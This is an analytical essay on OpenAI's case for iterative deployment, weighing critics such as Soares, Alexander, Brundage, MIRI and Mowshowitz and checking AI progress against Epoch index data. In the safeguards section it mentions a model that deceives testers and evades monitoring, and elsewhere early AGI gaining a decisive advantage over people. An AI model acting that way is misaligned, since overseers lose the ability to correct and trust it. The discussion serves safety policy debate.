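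The closest thing to a trigger was in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter's typical condition was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But that clause covers a rival's lead and does not cover harm from OpenAI's own releases. The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set capability levels for some dangers, which gave OpenAI clearer grounds for withholding a model. It set no such level for a race or for social disruption, two of the three harms OpenAI had named that February.

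### Whether weak systems prepare anyone for strong ones

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, commented on Altman's draft before publication. He welcomed the promise to treat the risks as existential, but he did not think that releasing weak systems would help with the "one shot" problems he expected. He thought the sharp change would come from the technology itself, whether or not companies released their models gradually. He guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If so, people might never get to learn from the first serious failure.

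Soares also pointed out that developers can learn from a model without releasing it, for example by studying its inner workings to find out how it produces its answers. He thought that if AI's abilities stopped advancing immediately, researchers would still have many years of safety work to catch up on. He suspected that Altman's argument was a rationalisation for continuing to do enjoyable work on more powerful systems.

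Soares told Altman that the draft's promise to "significantly change our plans" was too vague. The published version adds "around continuous deployment", which clarifies which plans would change but not when.

OpenAI can reply that it only hoped to "minimize" one-shot situations. Even if the last step is a large jump, earlier releases may leave people better prepared for it. OpenAI also planned to use AI to help people check the output of more complex models, which requires models good enough to be useful assistants. Researchers who stopped at the models of early 2023 might have learned a lot about those models but much less about how to supervise later ones.

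A further reply is that delay could make the leap larger. Suppose developers stopped improving AI for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper. Whoever started again could immediately train a far more powerful model, without the intermediate models that people might have learned from. Researchers call this a compute overhang. OpenAI gave it as one reason many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then develop slowly. An earlier start would leave less unused computing power for a sudden advance.

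This is a reasonable argument for steadily training better models but a weaker one for releasing them, since a company could study each model in private. A popular release may even add to the overhang by attracting money for more chips. The argument also assumes that a pause in AI development would not affect chip production. Soares's alternative is incomplete in practical terms, because he did not explain in these comments how anyone would persuade every developer to stop. The main disagreement is over whether a system that can overpower its makers will fail in ways that weaker systems have already shown.

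### Promises to be careful later

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compares OpenAI to an imaginary ExxonMobil that consults leading environmentalists and promises to do whatever they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps selling oil in the meantime. An environmentalist might be pleased by the tone but would want to know when that moment will come and why the company can't start now.

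Alexander granted that the comparison is imperfect, because each rise in temperature does some harm, whereas AI may be fairly harmless until it reaches a certain level. But he reported an objection from people who fear AI could be catastrophic, that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", or use up the time left before dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. If they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control it, though Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

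He also argued that OpenAI's reasoning did not support its pace of releases. A developer that really wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

Alexander guessed at OpenAI's best replies. One is that a careful developer with a two-year lead can slow down for two years before its rivals catch up. It will learn more by spending those years on nearly dangerous systems than on today's chatbots, so it should keep going now and slow down later.

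Another resembles the overhang argument. If researchers find the most efficient methods now, later progress will depend on building huge computing facilities, which is slow and hard to hide. Otherwise, an AI slightly smarter than people might find those methods and quickly make itself far smarter. Alexander's last reply is that at some point an AI will frighten governments and scientists into acting, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

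He doubted all of this. DeepMind and OpenAI had each thought they were building a lead, but competitors soon caught up. The safety researchers he had spoken to said they already had plenty to do with existing models. The plan also requires companies to give up profitable products for safety just when their technology is most valuable.

OpenAI held the finished GPT-4 back for more than six months, which is some evidence against the charge that it was simply rushing. But it used those months for its own testing, and the public still got GPT-4 only about four months after ChatGPT. Alexander's most useful criticism was that OpenAI should say in advance what would trigger its promises and what it would then do, much as an oil company might commit to change at 1.5 degrees of warming. He still thought the statement was worth having and that people should hold OpenAI to it.

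### Whether ChatGPT gave society a warning

Altman defended the launch in The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023). He said that the company could have kept building in private for five more years and then produced something "jaw-dropping", but that the public would have had no chance to prepare for the shock.

Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, according to Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024). Their paper, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. After the launch, articles more often linked AI with danger, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage. One reason may be that people could try the technology for themselves. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the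 launch as a focusing event that turned a usually abstract debate into something a broad public could experience.

Officials' views changed as well. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

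Neither study proves that ChatGPT caused these changes. Ryazanov and colleagues made no formal causal claim, and Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences. GPT-4, several image generators and rival chatbots came out between the two surveys. Still, ChatGPT was likely a large part of the cause, given the timing and size of the changes, and the evidence supports Altman on this point.

It is less clear that the warning was about AGI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition in policing, increased more than articles about long-term ones. Most articles made no central argument about risk. This coverage may have been a sensible response to the AI available at the time, but OpenAI had hoped that experience with those systems would also prepare society for much more powerful ones.

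Officials' concern about AI also grew faster than their competence to deal with it. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. Most of those laws dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes in political advertising. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

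### Whether ChatGPT sped up rivals

ChatGPT also got the attention of OpenAI's competitors, which may have shortened the time that gradual release was supposed to provide. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Toner co-wrote while she was still on OpenAI's board, makes this criticism. The paper, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is about costly signals, which are promises or threats that harm the sender if broken. One of its case studies looks at how companies release language models.

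Toner and her co-authors thought OpenAI had tried to signal its commitment to safety with GPT-4's detailed system card, but that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that signal. They reported that the launch created a sense of urgency inside large technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast-track "green lane" for new products.

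They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which quotes the passage, reports that the paper led to a confrontation between Altman and Toner.

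OpenAI's best defence is that its rivals already had the technology. Alexander noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had all produced comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. The evidence about Google concerns how it reviewed products, and does not show that anyone trained more powerful models sooner. But Anthropic had a chatbot and chose to wait, so an early release was not inevitable.

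Altman saw release as a way to hold rivals back. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case *Musk v. Altman*, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on people's own computers, before Stability AI or anyone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new projects to raise money. The quoted passage does not mention safety. The email was not about ChatGPT, which was released two months later and, if Toner and her co-authors are right, encouraged rivals instead.

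After the launch, Altman began to warn that competitors would care less than OpenAI about guardrails, as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers...*. The following month, OpenAI called for global governance of AI "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". By December 2025, Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" to put more resources into ChatGPT as Google and other rivals gained ground, according to Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*.

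OpenAI had listed an unsafe race among the harms that could make it change its deployment plans. Google's faster reviews ought to count as evidence of such a race, but OpenAI had set no threshold, so nobody could say whether they were enough to justify a change.

### Whether institutions are keeping pace

Altman has become less sure that society is getting the time it needs. Fore reports that in December 2025, when more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, he said he was worried about the rate of change. He wanted people to have time to adapt, and added, "you could imagine us getting that wrong". A developer can make each model only a little more capable than the last, but has much less control over how quickly hundreds of millions of people start to rely on it.

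The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar view of the US government. CNAS (2025) wrote in November that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government was "playing catch-up". It expected AI companies' voluntary information-sharing with the government to prove insufficient as the companies had more to lose from transparency. By July 2026 the government had a role in approving releases, but outsiders could not easily see how it reached its decisions. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch article about this lack of transparency in the cases of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable.

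This suggests that early access gets institutions to start adapting but doesn't give them enough time to finish. It doesn't mean that secrecy would have worked better, since a government that struggles to keep up with public models would probably know even less about hidden ones.

Ordinary users seem to have adjusted faster, at least in getting used to the technology. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large Reddit forum, found that people gradually came to treat ChatGPT as an everyday product. Not everyone understood its effects, however. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began rising soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Looking back, the researchers showed that their method could have detected the rise by October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

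CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article reporting that leading developers increasingly restrict access to their most capable systems, including GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because they could be misused in cybersecurity and biology. In 2023 OpenAI expected people to adapt to AI by experiencing its benefits and harms for themselves. The restrictions may well be prudent, but they let most people do this only with weaker models than the ones they need to prepare for.

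## The 2025 statement that AGI will arrive continuously

In March 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page on the principles behind its safety work. In 2023 Altman had argued for gradual release largely because nobody could foresee the path of AI, so developers would have to learn as they went. OpenAI now wrote that AI is advancing continuously towards AGI, and that deployment helps safety when progress is continuous.

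### The argument step by step

OpenAI begins by saying it used to think AGI would arrive at a single moment, when AI systems went from solving "toy problems" to changing the world. On that view, watching people use weak models would teach little about AGI, and extra caution with those models would serve only as practice for AGI.

OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one of a series of systems, each more useful than the last. On this view, a developer can prepare for each system by studying the one before it, but OpenAI repeats that laboratory work is not enough to prepare. It concludes that "in the continuous world view", deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

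Continuity alone justifies only studying models. A company can study a model without releasing it, as Soares had told Altman two years before, so the case for release depends on how much more real use teaches than private tests do. Release also carries risks, because people may misuse the model and competitors may hurry. Deployment aids safety on balance only if the lessons outweigh these risks, and OpenAI does not compare the two on the page.

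OpenAI also describes the alternative too narrowly when it writes that, in a discontinuous world, practising for AGI "is the only thing we can do". People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly could also work on theory, examine how models produce their answers, or try to persuade developers to wait.

### Four meanings of "continuous"

OpenAI does not define "continuous", and people use the word in at least four ways.

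One meaning of "continuous" is that progress stays on its past trend. The research group AI Impacts uses the word this way in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past data, and it measures the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. If the best score on a test had been rising by 4 points a year and a new system raised it by 40 overnight, the jump would be worth about ten years. AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument for expecting a large jump around AGI, though it considers the question open.

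A trend can still be steep. An ability that doubles every year stays on trend, but it grows more in its tenth year than in the previous nine combined.

"Continuous" can mean slow, so that large changes take decades and people have time to respond. It can mean that no single threshold or system separates a world without AGI from a world with it. Or it can mean that each system improves only slightly on the one before.

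| Meaning | Does OpenAI's conclusion need it? | What OpenAI offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| On the past trend | It helps with planning, but people can foresee a danger and still be unable to handle it | A remark that models have grown steadily more useful over the years |
| Slow in calendar time | Yes, so that society can adapt and lessons can reach the next system | Nothing; OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years |
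| No single threshold | No | A direct statement that the first AGI is one point in a series |
| Small steps between systems | Yes, so that lessons from one system apply to the next | A reference to "incrementally better capabilities", though OpenAI also calls chain-of-thought models a "new paradigm" |

OpenAI's clearest point is about the threshold, but this point supports its conclusion least, because a series of systems with no natural dividing line can still have large gaps between one system and the next. People can also set a threshold where no natural one exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* cites a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI partly as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit. A system could reach that profit threshold without being much different from the one before it.

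### Centuries of change

OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that this expectation fits badly with the claim that AGI will arrive continuously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares had led, published the response in a series whose pieces represent only their individual authors' views.

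The author considers two meanings of "continuous". If OpenAI means that progress will stay on trend, the forecast is odd, because such a transformation would need new processes, such as AI improving itself. Being able to predict the transformation also would not make it safer if the prediction is chaos. If OpenAI means that change will be slow and gradual, it contradicts itself, because it also expects centuries' worth of change in a few years. The author suspects that OpenAI needed to change its position to justify decisions its earlier statements would have ruled out, and could not find a consistent new position.

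The charge of contradiction is slightly overstated. OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years but did not say when it would end. Its forecast is consistent with a change that takes half a century, and also with a fast change that has no threshold, a reading the MIRI author does not consider. But neither reading helps the argument for deployment much. The lack of a threshold is not enough to support the conclusion, and OpenAI has given no reason to think the change will be slow.

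### Small steps and long intervals

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports a concern from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from anything it had deployed before.

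In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists five cases from OpenAI's history that felt to him like plausible jumps: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1, and the research agent Deep Research together with o3. This is one close observer's impression, and measurements may show a smoother path. But OpenAI's own use of the phrase "new paradigm" suggests that at least one step was more than a minor change.

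OpenAI could answer that a developer partly chooses the size of its steps, because it can release intermediate versions instead of saving up a year's improvements for one launch. The improvement from one system to the next is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases, so more frequent releases make each step smaller. But they also leave less time to learn from each system, and the developer still needs time to notice a fault, trace it and fix it.

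Suppose that fixing a fault takes a developer six months, and that the lessons apply to systems up to a year ahead at the 2024 rate of progress. AI can then advance at no more than twice its 2024 pace before the lessons stop carrying over. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, five times the 2024 pace, sustained for months, is one sign of Critical self-improvement. At that pace, AI would advance by two and a half years' worth of 2024 progress while the developer fixed one fault. These numbers are only an illustration, and some lessons, such as how scammers behave, may last through many models. Still, progress has to be slow relative to the time learning takes, even if each step is small.

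OpenAI may also have been shortening the testing stage of iterative deployment. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in April that the company now allowed days for safety tests that used to get months. Users would then discover more of the faults after release.

### When a small step has large effects

A small improvement in capability can have a large effect. Mowshowitz refers to arguments that AI is of limited use as long as a person has to stay in the loop, so removing the last need for a person would be a very large change. If a model can do nine of the ten steps in a job and a person must do the tenth, the work goes at the person's pace, and the person has a chance to catch mistakes. A slightly better model that can do the tenth step removes both the limit on speed and the human check.

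Safety methods may also stop working once models reach some level of ability. The MIRI author recalls OpenAI's own 2023 statement that people would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Models could improve at a steady pace and still pass the point where their supervisors can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

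OpenAI's main protection against surprises of this kind is to use several safeguards together, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. Mowshowitz doubts that the failures would be independent, because a model whose training has gone wrong and that can deceive its testers will probably be good at evading monitoring and enforcement too. If the four safeguards always failed together, one attack in ten would get through. He still favours using several safeguards, especially against misuse and strange accidents, but when the stakes are high he would count them as one extra chance at most.

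OpenAI recognises the problem and wants alignment methods that "improve rather than break" as models become more intelligent. It reports that o1's ability to reason has already helped align the model itself. It also believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but calls this "not yet proven". The argument about deployment therefore requires that the methods that keep one system safe also work on the next, in addition to a steady rise in usefulness.

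### A view already in print in 2023

The Decoder presented the page as a significant revision of OpenAI's thinking. OpenAI did not say when it changed its mind, but the new view was at least two years old, since *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already described the first AGI as a point along a continuum.

In 2023, however, OpenAI wanted to bring about a gradual transition by releasing weaker systems. In 2025 it treated continuity as a feature of the technology and gave it as a reason to release. The two arguments are compatible, but if AI begins to advance in jumps, the 2023 argument would be a reason to slow down and restore a gradual transition, while the 2025 argument would no longer support deployment.

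In 2025 OpenAI also left out its earlier views that progress toward AGI would be fast at the end and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. The first of these is the part of the 2023 forecast that fits least well with learning from one system at a time.

By 2025 many others held some form of the continuity view. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay defending the sudden takeoff scenario, complains that the vast majority of AI safety researchers regard it as extremely unlikely or already disproved. Mowshowitz, who criticised OpenAI's assumption at length, also expects AI to become far more useful before it can improve itself without people. He and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether precautions that work for one model will work for later ones.

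### The dispute over GPT-2

GPT-2 is OpenAI's only example of how it acted under the old view. OpenAI writes that it treated the model with "outsized caution" as practice for AGI, but also that it held the model back over "concerns about malicious applications". The second reason is separate from the first, because a worry about spam and fake news would justify caution whether AGI arrived suddenly or not.

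Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and had since left OpenAI, objected publicly. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He also said that none of that caution came from thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

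OpenAI's 2019 announcements mostly support him, since they gave misuse as the reason for the staged release. That August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* recommended staged release and sharing with partners as a likely "key foundation of responsible publication in AI". OpenAI is unlikely to have recommended the method so widely if it saw GPT-2 as a special exercise for AGI's arrival.

OpenAI's account has some basis, though. Clark described GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous research, and Brundage can't know what every colleague privately believed.

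Brundage also oversimplifies the history. OpenAI settled on a staged release only three months in. Releasing one finished system in steps foreshadowed the gradual releases of iterative deployment more than the practice of using lessons from one system to improve the next.

OpenAI's description of the episode exists in two wordings. Mowshowitz quotes one, and the other stood on the page later.

| Subject | Wording Mowshowitz quoted | Later wording |
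|---|---|---|
| Caution in a discontinuous world | The old view "leads to" treating systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "Safety lessons come from" treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI "didn't release the model" | OpenAI "initially didn't release the model" |

The word "initially" corrects a factual error, since OpenAI released all of GPT-2 within nine months. The other change affects the argument by presenting caution as also a way to learn something. In the earlier wording, which Mowshowitz quoted, caution is only a consequence of believing in a sudden AGI, and "disproportionate" makes it sound like a mistake. Nolan's article of 7 March 2025 quotes the phrase "outsized caution", so OpenAI had changed that sentence by then. The claim that Brundage disputed remains in both versions.

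Mowshowitz thought the fears about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what effects the model would have, and he describes iterative deployment as a way to find out while a developer can still switch the model off. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't describe GPT-2 well, because OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it.

### The burden of proof

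Brundage thought the history mattered for later releases. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them. Without that evidence, a company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI does not state such a rule, and elsewhere on the page it nearly rejects one. It writes that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it tries to develop safeguards even when a risk has caused no harm and is far from deployment. It also says it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure test settings when it cannot observe that behaviour in the real world.

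But Brundage's criticism of the example is fair. OpenAI's only example of great caution comes from a belief it says it has given up. Nolan read the passage as conceding that the critics of 2019 had been right. OpenAI doesn't go that far, since its caution was reasonable under the old view, but a reader could easily conclude that caution is no longer needed.

GPT-2 did no great harm, but that does not show whether withholding it was right. Suppose a developer delays 20 models, each with a 5% chance of causing serious harm if released immediately, and delay would prevent that harm. On average, 19 of the delays will look needless afterwards. The policy is still worthwhile if the one prevented harm would have been worse than the combined drawbacks of all 20 delays.

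The MIRI author thinks the burden of proof should apply before a company builds a dangerous system, rather than before it releases one. A company that says it is creating something far more intelligent than people, and that this could cause human extinction, should have to show that it won't. OpenAI instead plans to rely on future AI to help solve alignment. The author responds that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe, that it might become able to cause a catastrophe first, and that progress towards either capability is also progress towards the other.

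OpenAI would probably answer that the evidence for such a proof can come only from working with real systems. The MIRI author replies that scientists can test theories against existing observations and don't have to run an experiment they expect to be fatal. The author gives the example that more intelligent minds have a large advantage over less intelligent ones, and considers human history enough evidence for this principle.

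Both the MIRI author and Trager thought OpenAI was turning away from theory, and Trager found it strange to rely less on any useful tool. OpenAI's wording is milder than they suggest. It wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and it mentions formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that software meets its specification, as something future AI might help with. OpenAI can use theory and deployment together, but it declines to wait for theory to settle the matter first, which is what the MIRI author actually objects to.

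The author also compares OpenAI's stress on uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on climate. The comparison is unfair in one way, because those companies cast doubt on the harm from their products, whereas OpenAI says its technology could bring an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But all three present uncertainty as a reason to learn more while carrying on with their business.

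Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI does test models before release. But if it releases a model because it can't find every fault itself, some users will encounter the remaining faults first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad those faults can be.

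### Competitive pressure

OpenAI attributes the disagreement over ChatGPT's launch to differing views on whether AI progress is continuous. Mowshowitz thinks this overlooks the launch's main effects, which were to set off a surge of spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. These effects would help or harm safety whether or not progress is continuous.

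Other developers may also copy a released model's abilities by training on its answers, a method known as distillation. They may come to expect that everyone releases models as soon as they are ready, and feel they have to do the same. Someone who fully accepts the continuity view could therefore still oppose a particular release because it would leave less time before the next system.

Mowshowitz also expects competition to weaken human control. OpenAI wants people to stay in charge of its systems, but he thinks users will hand over decisions whenever doing so gets better results. He also expects companies that require human checks to lose business to those that don't. A developer may then have learned how its model behaves under supervision, while customers are using it unsupervised.

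Fortune (2025) reported that the April update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left room to release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The experts Fortune followed were divided over the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it.

There is a sensible argument for such an exception. One company's refusal to release a dangerous ability protects people less when the ability is already available elsewhere, as OpenAI found when others replicated GPT-2. But a second dangerous model can still add to the harm by making the ability cheaper or easier to obtain. If every developer had the same exception, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

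Commercial motives make these decisions harder to judge from outside. The Decoder noted that learning from deployed products suits OpenAI's commercial strategy, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and frequent critic of the company, called the page "marketing". Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, but that the safety case currently happens to support releasing them too. The danger is that later releases will still make money but no longer make anyone safer, so he says iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

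### The exceptions OpenAI allows

The page's sharpest critics also found much to like in it. Brundage praised most of it, Mowshowitz called it a strong document given its assumptions, and the MIRI author was glad that OpenAI had published its views and asked for disagreement.

OpenAI qualifies its conclusion by calling the lessons from earlier models "not definitive" and warning against assuming that present training methods will produce aligned models by default. The warning is close to what Trager and Mowshowitz argue. If OpenAI takes it seriously, it has to check which lessons still hold each time it changes how it trains a model, and cannot infer that they do from the series of earlier models.

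OpenAI also expects that some models may be too risky for general release. It might test them in secure settings, confine them to restricted environments or offer them only to trusted users. It might also keep a model internal and release only what the model produces, such as a new tool. OpenAI does not limit these options to the risk of misuse, so they could also apply to a model that is hard to control. Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes open deployment from closed deployment, in which a developer can responsibly take more risks because it has better options if something goes wrong.

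These exceptions limit the claim that deployment aids safety to models whose failures people can tolerate. For more dangerous models, OpenAI would accept learning less in order to keep control. This position is more defensible than the slogan, but it requires OpenAI to use what it has learned from safer models to recognise a dangerous one before releasing it.

OpenAI writes that it is "open to being wrong" about how progress will unfold. A new system could be far more capable than the trend of earlier ones predicted, which would count against continuity in AI Impacts' sense. Or a new system could fail seriously in a way that none of its predecessors had, even though its abilities were on trend. The second result would weaken the case for iterative deployment more, because the developer would have had no earlier instance of the failure to learn from.

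## Whether AI progress has been continuous

The argument that deployment aids safety depends on each AI system being a fairly small step from the last, which researchers can check against data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) offers a way to measure the steps and a record of progress in other technologies for comparison.

### Jumps in other technologies

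AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the number it took. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the discontinuity would be 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years. The group notes only discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

In 38 trends from about 21 fields, the researchers found 88 such jumps, 39 of them large. Some may reflect poor historical data. Only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers also judged a clear break with the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, produced roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

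About a third of the trends contained a large, clear break. This is a rough upper limit on the share for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain one. They found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found no such jump in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, won a major contest, but they had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

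Whether progress looks continuous can depend on the growth curve the researcher expects. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, which is faster than exponential growth.

### The largest steps in the Epoch index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by adapting a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

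In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first o1 models, which began the era of chain-of-thought, or reasoning, models. The record among models without reasoning had risen by about 6 points a year.

The two largest steps between successive record-holders both came from o1 models. Applying AI Impacts' method to Epoch's scores gives the following results.

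| Step | Gain in points | Years since last record | Years early at 6 points a year | Years early at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.64 | 0.23 | 6.64 ÷ 6 − 0.23 = 0.88 | 6.64 ÷ 14 − 0.23 = 0.24 |
| o1-mini to o1, December 2024 | 6.03 | 0.26 | 6.03 ÷ 6 − 0.26 = 0.74 | 6.03 ÷ 14 − 0.26 = 0.17 |
| Both steps together | 12.67 | 0.49 | 12.67 ÷ 6 − 0.49 = 1.62 | 12.67 ÷ 14 − 0.49 = 0.41 |

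Neither step comes near ten years. The slower rate may still be too high a baseline, since Epoch's fit includes some models released after o1. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only about 3 points a year. Against that rate, the two steps together arrived less than four years early.

But the ten-year threshold is almost impossible to reach here. At 6 points a year, a single model would have to gain more than 60 points, but the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 40. AI Impacts designed its test for technologies such as ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries. A developer who needs months to learn from a system would care about a much smaller jump. The September 2024 step was equal to 13 months of progress at the slower rate, and it came within 12 weeks of the previous record.

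Given Epoch's margins of error, o1-mini's score was within the range expected for the next record under the older trend. The full o1 scored 142.7, above the top of that range, which was about 139.

Every record since then, up to June 2026, is within about two points of a straight line. The largest step after o1 was 3.16 points, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is less than three months of progress at the newer rate. Extending Epoch's line to early September gives about 165 points. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which came out then, scored 166.

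Small differences between scores deserve little weight. Lee gave a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October it had 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has also changed the statistical model behind the index to better estimate its uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

The index therefore supports the continuity view in one sense, because the arrival of reasoning models changed the rate of progress more than it caused a sudden jump. AI Impacts found a similar change of pace in superconductors, but with a jump as well. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after a breakthrough in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

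### Sharp changes behind a smooth line

Scores on some individual tests rose far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On a second harness, with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context, Astra scored 99.9% the same day. Changing the tools around a model can therefore produce a large gain without a new model.

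Mantell and Stewart report another rapid change. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

A steady rise in capability can produce such leaps because a test's scores usually follow an S-curve. While a test is far too hard, even better models score close to zero. Scores then climb quickly as models reach the level of most questions, and level off near 100%. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this shape to how people build benchmarks, typically with too little spread between the easiest and hardest questions.

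ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough check of this explanation. The standard formula for such a curve is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a sets how steeply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in March, has an ECI of about 155, and Astra has 166. A curve through their ARC-AGI-3 scores has a steepness of about 0.53 per ECI point, so an ordinary-looking gain of 11 points raises the score from 0.5% to 62.7%.

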